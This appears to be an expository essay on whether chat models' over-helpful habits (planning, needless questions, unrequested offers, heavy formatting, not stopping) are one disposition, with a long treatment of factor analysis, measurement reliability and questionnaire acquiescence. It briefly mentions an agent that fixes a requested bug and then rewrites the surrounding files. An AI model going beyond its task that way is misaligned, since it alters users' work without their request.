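# Over-Helpful Behaviour in Chat Models: One Disposition or Several Tendencies

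## The five habits and what it would mean for them to be one

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written requests in ordinary language, and they often do more than the user asked. A model may announce a plan for a trivial job, ask a question whose answer it does not need, propose further work, break two sentences into headings and bullet points, or carry on after it has dealt with the request. Any of these five habits is over-helpful when it exceeds what the request needs. It is an open question whether the five are one disposition or several tendencies that can vary separately, and the answer affects how developers should measure and correct them.

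If a user asks how long to boil an egg, one line is enough: six to seven minutes in boiling water for a soft yolk, ten to twelve for a hard one. The following invented reply shows all five habits.

> I'll go through timing first, then peeling, then storage. Before I start, how large are your eggs, and do you like the yolk soft or hard?
>
> **Timing**
> - **Soft yolk:** 6–7 minutes
> - **Hard yolk:** 10–12 minutes
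>
> **Peeling and storage**
> - Cool the eggs in iced water before you peel them.
> - Boiled eggs keep in the fridge for several days.
>
> Would you like me to put together a week of egg breakfasts?

The reply opens with a plan, followed by a question that the user has no chance to answer before the reply continues. It presents two numbers in a list under a heading. After the answer, it adds advice on peeling and storage, and it ends with an offer of work that the user didn't request.

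### The habits and their uses

None of these habits is a fault in itself. Excessive planning is stating or revising a plan when the model could do the task as well without one. On long tasks a plan can be valuable, because a user who reads that the model intends to rewrite a database before backing it up can object in time. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how 18 models go about everyday tasks, sorts visible planning into four kinds, from no plan to one that governs the work throughout. Its rubric leaves the label off when a task is too simple to need planning. Some planning never reaches the user. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, that some of them write a hidden chain of thought (private reasoning) before the final answer. A plan there takes time and computation, but the user doesn't have to read it, and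 a test that covers only replies will miss it.

A clarifying question asks what the user wants, before or instead of an answer. It is needless when the user's reply would not change the answer, or when one short answer covers every likely case, as with the two yolks. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' guidelines, reproduces OpenAI's rule that the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. Instead of asking a trivial question, the model may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with missing details, applies a narrower test, under which a question is unnecessary if the task already contains the information. The question about egg size is not needless by that test, since the user never gave the size, but it probably is by OpenAI's. Users would also disagree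 about whether some questions are needed. In an example from Song and colleagues, a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use automatically; Claude asks about the device, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. The question may be welcome to a parent who wants advice for one particular tablet but not to one in a hurry.

A proactive offer is an unrequested proposal of further help. Before building their benchmark, Song and colleagues drew up their categories of behaviour from agents' work on 17 other tasks. In one of those tasks, a user whose Gmail account has been hacked asks for a numbered list of what to do. A model that offers to draft a warning to the user's contacts may well be suggesting something the user had not thought of. Other proactive offers are harder to justify.

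Heavy structuring means using headings, lists, bold text or tables that the content does not call for. A numbered list is right for the Gmail user, who asked for one and has steps to follow in order. A table is probably right for comparing two loans on four terms, but two boiling times should go in a sentence.

Failure to stop means continuing to write or act after the model has met the request. Many chat models now work as agents that can search the web, run code or edit files, and an agent that fixes the bug it was given may go on to rewrite the files around it. Stopping is also something the model does, since OpenAI's Model Spec lists the signal that ends a turn among the things the model generates, alongside the text. Some continuation is useful, such as a warning that the advice just given is dangerous for a particular group of people. I think Song and colleagues' rubric for scope draws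 the line sensibly by exempting explanations that support the answer unless they materially broaden or displace it.

### Judging excess

To call any of this excessive, one needs a standard for what the request required. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, supply one for simple requests. For each of 304 prompts they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. If that answer has B characters and the model's reply has L, the excess is

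$$\max(0,\; L - B).$$

For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal answer is "George Orwell", at 13 characters. A model that replies "George Orwell wrote 1984." uses 25, so it scores 12, which no user would mind. Asked which planet is the largest in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 added correct but unnecessary diameters and comparisons with the Earth.

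The minimal answer depends on the request, so whether a habit counts as over-helpful does too. If the user types only "help", Borisov and colleagues treat a short clarifying question as the minimal answer. Many models offered generic assistance instead, so the over-helpful replies to these prompts were often those that did not ask a question.

This measure is of limited use for studying the five habits. It gives a reply's total length without showing whether a plan, an offer or a list produced it, and it leaves out the Markdown characters that create headings, lists and bold text. It also works only where people can agree on a shortest adequate reply; Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped prompts that caused repeated disagreement. Nobody could write such a baseline for "help me plan eight lessons on energy transfer", because what suffices depends a good deal on the teacher.

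### How a chat model acquires habits

Companies train chat models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning then uses example conversations to teach it to write the assistant's replies. In preference training, people or other AI models compare replies to the same request. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores new replies, then adjust the chat model towards replies that score well.

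Any of these stages could contribute a habit. The pretraining text includes many web pages with headings, the writers of example replies may like to end by offering more help, and raters may favour answers that look thorough.

A finished model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that the company or an application developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the prompt for that model in the company's chat apps as of 24 July 2026. Under this prompt, the model should keep responses brief and may use lists when the user asks for them or when the content has enough facets for lists to help. It should ask no more than one question per response and attempt even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. It should not try to keep a user who is ready to leave talking. An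 earlier Anthropic prompt allowed unrequested lists only where they were essential to clear expression, so what counts as heavy structuring has changed even within one company.

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that one can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before someone told it not to. On that reading, separate sentences about length, lists and questions point to separate problems. But this is weak evidence for separable tendencies, because a prompt writer would also add a sentence for each visible effect of a single tendency.

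### Three meanings of "one disposition"

Calling the five habits one disposition can mean that they occur together, that they share a cause inside the model, or that the same training pressure produced them.

If the habits occur together, a model that asks many needless questions should also plan more, make more offers, use more headings and lists, and run on longer than other models do. The frequency of its questions would then predict the other four habits. If the habits are separable, it would predict them little better than chance. Song and colleagues found mostly weak associations among the behaviours they labelled, but their labels cover decorative symbols rather than headings and lists, and only indirectly measure when a model stops, through scope.

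Whether the habits occur together also depends on whether we compare models or individual replies. Suppose model A uses headings in 60% of its replies and asks a needless question in another 30%, never both in the same reply. Model B does the same in 10% and 5%, again never both. Headings and questions rise together across the two models, but within either model a reply with headings never contains a needless question. Definitions can also create a correlation. A closing offer is text that follows a complete answer, so counting it as both "proactive offer" and "failure to stop" builds a correlation into the data.

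As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A shared internal cause would be a pattern in these activations that strengthens all five habits as it grows. Researchers can test for one by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and watching what changes. If the habits share a cause, steering against one should also change the other four. If they are separable, steering against headings should leave the rate of needless questions roughly the same. But an intervention that merely shortens every reply will leave less room for all five habits, so a drop in all five would not by itself reveal a disposition to be over-helpful.

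The claim about training pressure is that the same pressure in training produced all five habits. Perhaps raters preferred answers that looked thorough, and plans, questions, offers, headings and extra paragraphs all made answers look thorough. If so, a new model trained without that preference should show less of all five. Separable tendencies would more likely have different origins. Headings might come from raters' comparisons, for example, and questions from example dialogues whose writers wanted the assistant to check before acting. Borisov and colleagues suggest that preference training explains excess length, but they measured finished models and did not test this explanation.

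Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. If a company trains its model on replies full of headings and, in an unrelated project, on dialogues full of offers, while a rival does neither, headings and offers will go together across the two models without a common mechanism or a common pressure. A product setting can have a similar effect across conversations. The May 2024 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) described a planned "interactive" setting. With it on, the model would default to Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions, and with it off, to minimal formatting and nothing beyond the requested content. Several habits would then rise and fall together across conversations because a developer had changed the setting. A model that had learned to obey the setting might also have formed a single internal representation of it, but the correlation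 would not prove that. The October 2025 version lists only a limit on length among its settings.

Conversely, the habits might share a cause that stays hidden. Raters' choices might strengthen an internal pattern that amounts to "be thorough", and separate safety training that rewards the model for checking before it acts might happen to strengthen the same pattern. The habits would then have a single cause, even though two kinds of training had strengthened it. If one product's system prompt bans lists and another's bans questions, someone who only counts habits in replies could miss the connection.

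Finally, a single training pressure might work through unrelated mechanisms. Raters who prefer thoroughness could teach a model both to add headings to how-to answers and to ask questions about vague requests, two habits that would seldom appear in the same conversation. If every company's raters had the same preference, models might not differ enough for comparisons between them to reveal the link either. Behaviour does depend heavily on the type of request. In Borisov and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 wrote a median of 190 excess characters on ambiguous inputs and 21 on one-line coding tasks, whereas GPT-4.1 mini wrote 30 and 155 respectively. These figures cover only length, but they make it hard to summarise either model's excess in one number.

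The five habits could also be two tendencies, for example, since questions and offers both invite the user to respond, while plans, headings and extra paragraphs all add material to the reply.

### What depends on the answer

Developers want to know whether the five habits share a disposition because they could then correct all five with one intervention. The right intervention depends on how the habits are connected. If developers know only that the habits occur together, they could test for one and estimate the others, but would not know what to change. If the habits share an internal cause, developers could adjust it in a finished model, but reducing the cause of needless questions might also reduce useful ones, such as asking a user who types only "help" what they need. If the habits share a training pressure, developers could change the preference data for the next model, but might have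 no quick repair for the current one.

If the tendencies are separable, each habit needs its own test and its own correction. For example, a model that has stopped adding headings to an answer about how long to boil an egg may still offer to plan a week of egg breakfasts. Developers would also have to check every correction for spillover, a change in one habit caused by training or steering aimed at another.

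## How to test whether the habits go together

Suppose a researcher scores forty chat models on all five habits. The natural first step is to compute the correlation for each of the ten pairs of habits. A correlation is close to 1 if the models that score high on one habit also score high on the other, and close to 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other. The researcher needs to look at the pattern across all ten correlations. One or two high ones would be weak evidence that all five habits go together, since two habits can share a cause that doesn't affect the other three.

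### One factor or two

Factor analysis is the usual method for studying such a pattern. As *Algorithmic jingle jungle* recounts, Spearman developed it to explain why people's scores on different cognitive tests rise together. The method infers one or more unobserved variables, called factors, from the correlations among the measured ones. With a single factor, a chat model's score on habit $i$ is

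$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i,$$

where $F$ is the model's position on the shared disposition, $\lambda_i$ is the habit's loading (the strength of its relation to the factor), and $e_i$ is whatever affects that habit alone, including measurement error. All scores are in standard units. If the $e$ terms are unrelated to $F$ and to one another, the correlation between two habits is the product of their loadings:

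$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

If all five habits load on one factor, at .8 for planning, .7 for questions, .6 for offers, .7 for structuring and .8 for failure to stop, then planning and questions correlate at .8 × .7 = .56. The lower left half of this table gives all ten correlations for this case. The upper right half gives the correlations for the same loadings with two unrelated factors, one behind planning, structuring and failure to stop, and the other behind questions and offers.

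| | Planning | Questions | Offers | Structuring | Failure to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | – | 0 | 0 | .56 | .64 |
| Questions | .56 | – | .42 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers | .48 | .42 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Structuring | .56 | .49 | .42 | – | .56 |
| Failure to stop | .64 | .56 | .48 | .56 | – |

Four of the correlations are the same in both halves. A study that measured only planning, structuring and failure to stop would find a strong single factor in either case.

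The researcher can also test for a single factor without estimating any loadings. If one factor explains the correlations among four habits, then splitting the habits into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same product however the pairs are formed. In the one-factor example, the correlation between planning and questions (.56) times the correlation between offers and structuring (.42) is about .235, and so is the correlation between planning and offers (.48) times the correlation between questions and structuring (.49). In the two-factor example, one way of pairing these habits gives .235 and the other two give zero.

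Squaring a loading gives the share of a habit's variation that the factor explains. For offers this is .36, so nearly two-thirds of the variation between models in how often they make offers would come from something else. Even if the habits share a real disposition, one habit may therefore be a poor predictor of another.

Five scores per model are also very few for this method. They give ten correlations, and a one-factor model estimates five loadings from them, which leaves five degrees of freedom for testing its fit. A two-factor model estimates nine values and leaves only one, so almost any data would fit. A correlation of .42 between questions and offers could come from loadings of .7 and .6 or from two loadings of about .65. Measuring each habit in several ways would address these problems.

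### Rotation

When there are two or more factors, the same correlations fit many different sets of loadings. In matrix form the model is

$$R = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi,$$

where $R$ holds the correlations, $\Lambda$ the loadings and $\Psi$ the variance specific to each habit. Multiplying $\Lambda$ by any rotation matrix leaves $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$ unchanged, much as turning a map leaves the distances between towns unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a rotation, usually one that gives each habit a large loading on one factor and small loadings elsewhere. Varimax, the most common choice, does this while keeping the factors at right angles, which means uncorrelated.

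That restriction can hide a correlation between factors. Suppose the two factors in the example correlate at .6, so that models which add more material also tend to invite more replies. Planning's true loadings are .8 on the first factor and 0 on the second. Varimax, which must keep its axes at right angles, gives it loadings of .76 and .25, and gives questions .22 and .66. An analyst who ignores loadings below .3, a common practice, would report two unrelated tendencies, because only those small loadings show the overlap.

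An oblique rotation, such as oblimin or promax, estimates the correlation between factors, while varimax fixes it at zero. According to *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, varimax makes a general factor harder to find when one exists, and an oblique rotation has no disadvantage if the factors are uncorrelated. An oblique rotation is therefore the better default for the five habits. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used varimax on records of agents at work, so the method itself made the factors in each analysis uncorrelated.

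### Between models, between prompts and within replies

The correlations above are between models' average scores. The researcher could instead take one model, measure how often each habit appears on each prompt, and correlate those rates across prompts. She could also send the model the same prompt a hundred times and check whether the replies that contain an offer also tend to contain headings.

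As with models A and B earlier, these correlations can differ, partly because prompts differ. Suppose a model uses headings in 80% of its replies to how-to questions and 10% of its replies to factual questions, and makes offers at the same rates. Suppose too that headings and offers are independent among replies to any one prompt. The correlation across prompts is then almost perfect, because how-to questions bring out both habits, while the correlation among repeated replies to one prompt is zero. A researcher who pooled equal numbers of both kinds of reply and ignored the prompts would get a correlation of .49. Across models the correlation could even be negative, if the companies that train their models to use many headings also discourage offers.

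Evidence from a related problem suggests that this is a practical concern. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) used language models to simulate people and compared the results with published psychology research. The simulations matched the direction of the relations in meta-analyses 84.3% of the time, but they consistently failed to reproduce how strongly one person's states correlate over time.

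Whether to measure correlations across models or across repeated replies from the same model depends on the claim. A developer who wants to test one habit and estimate the other four needs the correlation across models. Correlations across repeated replies are better evidence about a shared internal cause, but only if that cause fluctuates from reply to reply. A disposition that differs between models but is constant within each would produce no correlation across repeated replies, so finding none does not rule out such a disposition. How much of the variation lies between models also matters. Zhao and colleagues kept a feature of agent behaviour if at least a tenth of its variance was between models, which could leave nine-tenths among runs of the same model.

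### Correcting for unreliable scores

A score based on a few prompts is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. To estimate it, a researcher can split the prompts at random into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Because each half has fewer prompts than the full test, this correlation, $r$, underestimates the full test's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, corrects for this. If the halves correlate at .33, the estimated reliability of the full test is about .50.

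Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without the noise. If questions and offers correlate at .30 and each score has a reliability of .50,

$$\frac{.30}{\sqrt{.50 \times .50}} = .60.$$

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports reliabilities that low, between .31 and .62, for human ratings of the models' behaviour. If Song and colleagues' labels are similarly noisy, the mostly weak associations they found among agents' behaviours could understate the real ones.

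The correction doubles the uncertainty along with the estimate. With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .30 is about −.11 to .62. After the correction it is −.22 to 1.24, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If a judge misreads a friendly tone as both an offer and a failure to stop, part of the .30 is shared error, which the correction also inflates.

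The researcher also has to estimate reliability from the same models and prompts as the correlation, rather than borrow it from another study, because reliability depends on how much the things being scored differ. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that marks answers against a checklist and gets 4.72% of the marks wrong. Changing only how much the answers differed from one another moved a standard reliability coefficient from .01 to .68. Likewise, if all forty models use headings about equally often, even very accurate scoring will give a low reliability, because there is hardly any real difference to detect.

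### Controlling for length

Long replies have more room for every habit, so a natural suggestion is to control for length. A partial correlation does this by removing from each habit the part that length predicts and correlating what remains. If offers and headings correlate at .50, and each correlates at .70 with length, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{.50 - .70 \times .70}{\sqrt{(1-.70^2)(1-.70^2)}} = \frac{.01}{.51} \approx .02.$$

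A single disposition could also produce the .02 that remains between offers and headings after controlling for length. If it loads .71 on offers, .71 on headings and .99 on length, because length sums up nearly everything an over-helpful model does, the three correlations are the same and so is the .02. Controlling for length would then remove the disposition itself, so the .02 doesn't show that offers and headings have nothing in common except that both turn up in long replies.

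Controlling for reply length is a problem because headings and offers add words, so they partly cause the length. Controlling for a consequence of two habits can even create a correlation between them where none existed. Suppose offers and headings are uncorrelated, but each correlates at .50 with length because it adds text. Their partial correlation, controlling for length, is then −.25/.75, or −.33. Among replies of exactly 200 words, one that uses forty of them on an offer has forty fewer for a list.

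*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) uses partial correlation to control for the length of a judge's written analysis, and infers that the judge's biases all work through length. That may be right in its setting, but a partial correlation alone cannot distinguish a cause from a by-product.

It is safer to measure length without the words that belong to the habits. The researcher can delete the offer and the headings and use the word count of the remaining text as the control. She can also set the length directly by asking for replies of about 150 words. If offers and headings still occur together at a fixed length, differences in length do not explain the relation. If the relation disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because a word limit may itself suppress the habits.

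### Tasks, judges and small samples

Differences in task and software, like differences in length, can make separate habits look like one disposition. An agent runs inside a harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools. If one company's model appears mostly in a harness that requires a written plan and a closing summary, planning and failure to stop will seem to go together in that model. Zhao and colleagues subtract an estimated offset for each task and each harness, and discard harnesses that ran only one model, because the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's. A single offset per task cannot correct for everything, because the ranking of two models can reverse from one task to another, as it did for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 mini in Borisov and colleagues' results. The only reliable protection is to give every model the same prompts under the same conditions.

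Judges can also introduce a halo effect, in which a person or model who finds a reply overeager gives it higher scores on all five habits, including those it barely shows. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 student essays on five competencies. After a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each competency, the leftover scores still correlated at .26 on average, ranging from .15 to .49 across judges. Trained human raters did no better in a comparison on matched essays, though Sunkavalli regards that question as open.

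A halo of this size could look like a modest disposition. When Sunkavalli asked six cheaper judges for all five scores at once, the median leftover correlation was .31. If the judge alone produced correlations of .31 among five unrelated habits, a factor analysis would find one factor with loadings of about .56. Asking for each competency in a separate request lowered the median to .16, which still corresponds to loadings of .40. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges one criterion at a time for this reason.

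*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that separate requests are enough. The study's four judges compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and for most pairs of criteria the scores correlated above .93. Judging each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but did not change how the models ranked. Some of the correlation may be genuine, since a better model can be better at most things. But correlations across models depend heavily on how the models rank, so separate requests might do little to lower them. Researchers can avoid this problem for headings and stock offers by counting them with a program.

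The number of models limits which correlations this test can detect. With 25 models, an observed correlation has to reach about .40 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level; with 80, it has to reach about .22. Collecting more replies from each model makes the scores more reliable but doesn't increase the number of models. Several versions from one company are not independent cases, because they probably share training data and methods. In Contreras's study, a single factor implied a correlation of at least .32 between two measures, but an observed correlation of .18 was not low enough to reject the single-factor explanation.

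Finally, some habits cannot occur in the same reply. A model that asks a question and waits for the answer cannot also fill that reply with headings. If it asks first in 40% of replies and uses headings in half of the rest, questions and headings correlate at −.53 across its replies, however strong its tendency towards each. Testers can avoid this by answering the model's question with a scripted reply, letting it continue, and scoring headings on the answer it eventually gives.

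### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The remaining difficulty is to separate the correlation that comes from the habits themselves from the correlation that comes from how they were measured. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In this invented example, a counting program and a language model judge each measure both habits.

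| | Offers, counted | Headings, counted | Offers, judged | Headings, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers, counted | (.90) | | | |
| Headings, counted | .20 | (.95) | | |
| Offers, judged | .60 | .15 | (.80) | |
| Headings, judged | .15 | .65 | .55 | (.80) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* notes that these take the place of each measure's correlation with itself. The program's and the judge's scores correlate at .60 for offers and .65 for headings, so the two methods seem to measure the same habits. The judge's scores for offers correlate with its scores for headings at .55. When the program scores one habit and the judge scores the other, the correlation is only .15, so most of the .55 probably comes from the judge.

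If the two cross-method values had been .50 instead of .15, the conclusion would reverse, because offers counted by program would predict headings judged by a model almost as well as they predict offers judged by that model. Researchers usually use Campbell and Fiske's method to show that two traits are distinct. Here that is the open question, so the correlations between different habits measured by different methods are the most informative numbers in the table.

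Method effects can be very strong in questionnaires given to chat models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined 29 questionnaires with differing shares of reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait. The larger that share, the less consistent the models' answers were across a questionnaire's items, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 for people. A set of items all worded in the same direction could therefore make almost any group of habits look like one disposition.

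### A study that could decide the question

No published study appears to have measured all five habits on the same models. Such a study could start with at least eighty models from as many developers as possible, all run with the same system prompt and harness. It would need separate prompts for each habit that give the habit a chance to appear. It could test for excessive planning with simple jobs, needless questions with vague but answerable requests, offers of further help with complete and closed requests, and headings with short factual questions. Testing for failure to stop would require agent tasks with an unmistakable end, such as correcting one spelling in one file.

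Where possible, each prompt should be paired with a similar one for which the behaviour is appropriate. "Suggest a name for my cat" needs no clarifying question, but "Book me a flight" does. Two models might both ask questions on 30% of the prompts that don't need them, but if one asks on 90% of the prompts that do and the other on 35%, only the first asks mainly when a question is useful. These pairs would also show whether models that overdo the habits are more active in general or worse at judging what a request needs.

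Each habit should have at least three measures, perhaps a count made by a program, ratings by people, and ratings by a language model that judges one habit per request. Researchers could then fit a factor model to the fifteen scores, with a factor for each habit, a factor for each method and, if the data support it, a general factor above the five habits. If a strong general factor remained after they removed method effects, and appeared again when they left out each developer in turn, that would be good evidence that the habits occur together, though it would not show why.

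The researchers need interventions for that. They could take several models, reduce one habit at a time by further training or by steering, and measure all five habits before and after. The results would form a five-by-five table, with the targeted habit in the rows and the measured habit in the columns. If an intervention against questions works by lowering the shared factor by one standard unit, the loadings from the first example imply that questions should fall by .7, planning by .8, offers by .6, structuring by .7 and failure to stop by .8. If it lowers only what is specific to questions, the other four habits should not change. Using the loadings this way assumes that loadings estimated from differences between models also describe changes inside one model. That may well be false, and the experiment would test it too.

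A comparison group trained only to write shorter replies would show how much of any spillover comes from length. One intervention without spillover would not refute a shared cause, since it might have affected only what is specific to its target habit. If five interventions by two different methods each changed only one habit, a shared internal cause would be hard to defend. If the same models still showed a general factor, the most likely explanation would be that developers tend to train several of the habits in together, and developers could still remove the habits one at a time.

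## What models say about themselves, and what they do

The cheapest way to measure all five habits would be to ask the models about them. A questionnaire can include many statements about each habit, which gives a factor analysis far more data than five scores. But it is useful only if a model's answers are evidence of how it behaves. Contreras tested this with statements about the habits of chat models, whereas earlier studies had mostly used questionnaires written for people.

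One researcher wrote 300 items covering twelve kinds of behaviour, among them verbosity, hedging and volunteering more than the user asked for. 240 are direct statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", which the model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About half of these are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the behaviour. The other 60 items describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

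The study covers proactive offers, heavy structuring and failure to stop. Contreras kept 100 statements in the final questionnaire, and none mentions a plan or a clarifying question.

### Five factors

Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 direct statements and found five factors, which he named Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. To check them, he ran the analysis separately on each half of the runs and compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern. The coefficients for the five factors ranged from .957 to .976, and researchers usually treat two factors as the same when the coefficient is above .95.

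Because both halves come from the same 25 models, the check mainly shows that each model answers consistently. As Contreras acknowledges, it can't show that another 25 models would produce the same factors. He also repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor in every run, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence of the Verbosity factor fell to .611.

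The number of factors is also uncertain. Contreras had planned to use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor extracted from random data would. This gave 19 factors. He judged many of them to be small by-products of the method, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and chose five, which together explain 31.2% of the variance.

The five-factor model did not fit the held-out runs well. Contreras had set a target in advance of above .90 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model scored .528 when each statement could load on only one factor and .646 when statements could load on several. The index tends to fall as the number of statements per factor grows, and a second measure of fit did meet its target. Even so, the five factors are a convenient summary of these answers and do not show that chat models have five tendencies.

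### Where the habits landed

Twelve of the 29 Responsiveness statements are about keeping answers short, staying within the question, stopping, or not suggesting anything further. A model scores high on Responsiveness by disagreeing with them. The Verbosity factor has 19 statements, mostly about disclaimers, preambles, unrequested background and offers of more help, and a model scores high by agreeing with them. The only statement about headings and lists belongs to the Deference factor and is reverse-scored, so a model that reports using them scores lower on Deference.

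These look like separable tendencies, with failure to stop on one factor, extra context and disclaimers on another, and headings on a third, although some behaviours appear on two factors at once. The table paraphrases three pairs of statements and gives the size of each loading.

| | On Responsiveness | On Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | Ends with the answer, without a question or offer (.56) | Often ends by offering help with a related task (.51) |
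| Extra context | Stops once the question is answered (.47) | Gives background that the question does not require (.58) |
| New topics | Introduces none unless the user asks (.63) | Mentions related topics to open up new directions (.62) |

The statements in each row are close to opposites. For example, a model that often ends its replies with an offer of more help can't also usually end them with the answer. If models' answers reflected their behaviour, or even a consistent picture of themselves, both statements in a row should load on the same factor with opposite signs, because they would presumably measure the same tendency.

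### Agreement as another explanation

People answering questionnaires have some tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect in human surveys. If models differ in how readily they agree, agreement with opposite statements will rise and fall together across models, and this pattern can look like a trait in a factor analysis.

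Contreras's item tables fit this explanation, though he does not draw that conclusion. Within each factor, agreeing with any statement moves the score in the same direction. Agreement lowers the score for all 29 Responsiveness statements and all 26 Deference statements, and raises it for all 16 on Guardedness, all 10 on Boldness and all 19 on Verbosity. Contreras describes the factors as containing items that load in both directions, including 11 of the 29 on Responsiveness, but those signs are relative to the direction in which he originally wrote each statement. When the signs are converted back into plain agreement, all 29 load in the same direction.

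Some factors contain statements that contradict each other. A model scores higher on Responsiveness if it disagrees that it treats instructions as a starting point (.80, the highest loading on the factor), and also if it disagrees that it follows instructions exactly as stated (.49). It scores higher on Boldness if it agrees that it states things plainly without qualification, and also if it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. The Verbosity statements are more coherent, since nearly all of them describe adding or softening something. But agreeing with any of them raises the score, so the scale can't distinguish a model that describes itself as wordy from one that tends to agree with statements in general.

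A simple model of the answers shows why. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* writes model $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ the model's bias towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The key $k_j$ is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. Apart from noise, the average answer is $\theta_i + b_i$ on forward items and $2m - \theta_i + b_i$ on reversed ones. With both averages, a researcher can solve for the trait and the bias. With forward items alone she has only their sum, and no amount of repetition will separate them.

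The same model gives a test for questionnaires that do have both kinds of item. If $\rho$ is the correlation across models between the forward and reversed averages, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −.82 among people and .68 among 56 language models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a habit of pleasing the questioner does not fully explain the bias. Ten proprietary models showed about half as much bias as the open ones on average, but still more than twice the human level.

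Those figures come from human personality and risk questionnaires, and the share could be lower for statements about chat behaviour. But Contreras found a similar problem when he gave the 25 models in his study a standard human personality inventory. Their average score for extraversion was 3.89 on forward items and 3.26 on reversed ones, a gap he attributes to acquiescence. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a scale's items agree, was .932 for the forward items alone and .167 for the full scale. The five factors in his own questionnaire have alphas of .930 to .974. However, *Apparent Psychological Profiles* found alphas of .85 to .96 on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, where bias alone could produce such values.

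The correlations between the scales also suggest a shared tendency to agree. Contreras reports correlations of −.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, −.64 between Deference and Guardedness, and .43 between Responsiveness and Deference. If all five scales are rescored so that a high score means agreement, all three correlations become positive. The other seven correlations, calculated from the scores he prints for individual models, are also positive, and all ten range from about .09 to .64. A model that agrees more than others with one set of statements tends to agree more with every other set, including those that describe caution and those that describe boldness.

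Gemma 3 27B agreed both that it keeps to the question and that it goes beyond it. Its answers averaged 4.35 on the Verbosity statements and 4.51 on the Responsiveness statements. Even if it gave a 5 to every Responsiveness statement unrelated to brevity, stopping or offers, it must have averaged at least 3.8 on the twelve that concern them. GPT-5.4 Nano's answers were more consistent. They averaged 1.81 on Verbosity, far below any other model's, and about 3.8 on Responsiveness, as expected from a model that describes itself as brief.

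Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the consistency of his scales, and says that readers should treat Boldness and Verbosity as containing forward items only. To reassure them, he notes that forward and reversed items within a factor differ by no more than 0.22 points. If that comparison sorts items by the direction in which he first wrote them, it can't detect a general pull towards agreement, because agreement moves the factor score the same way for both groups.

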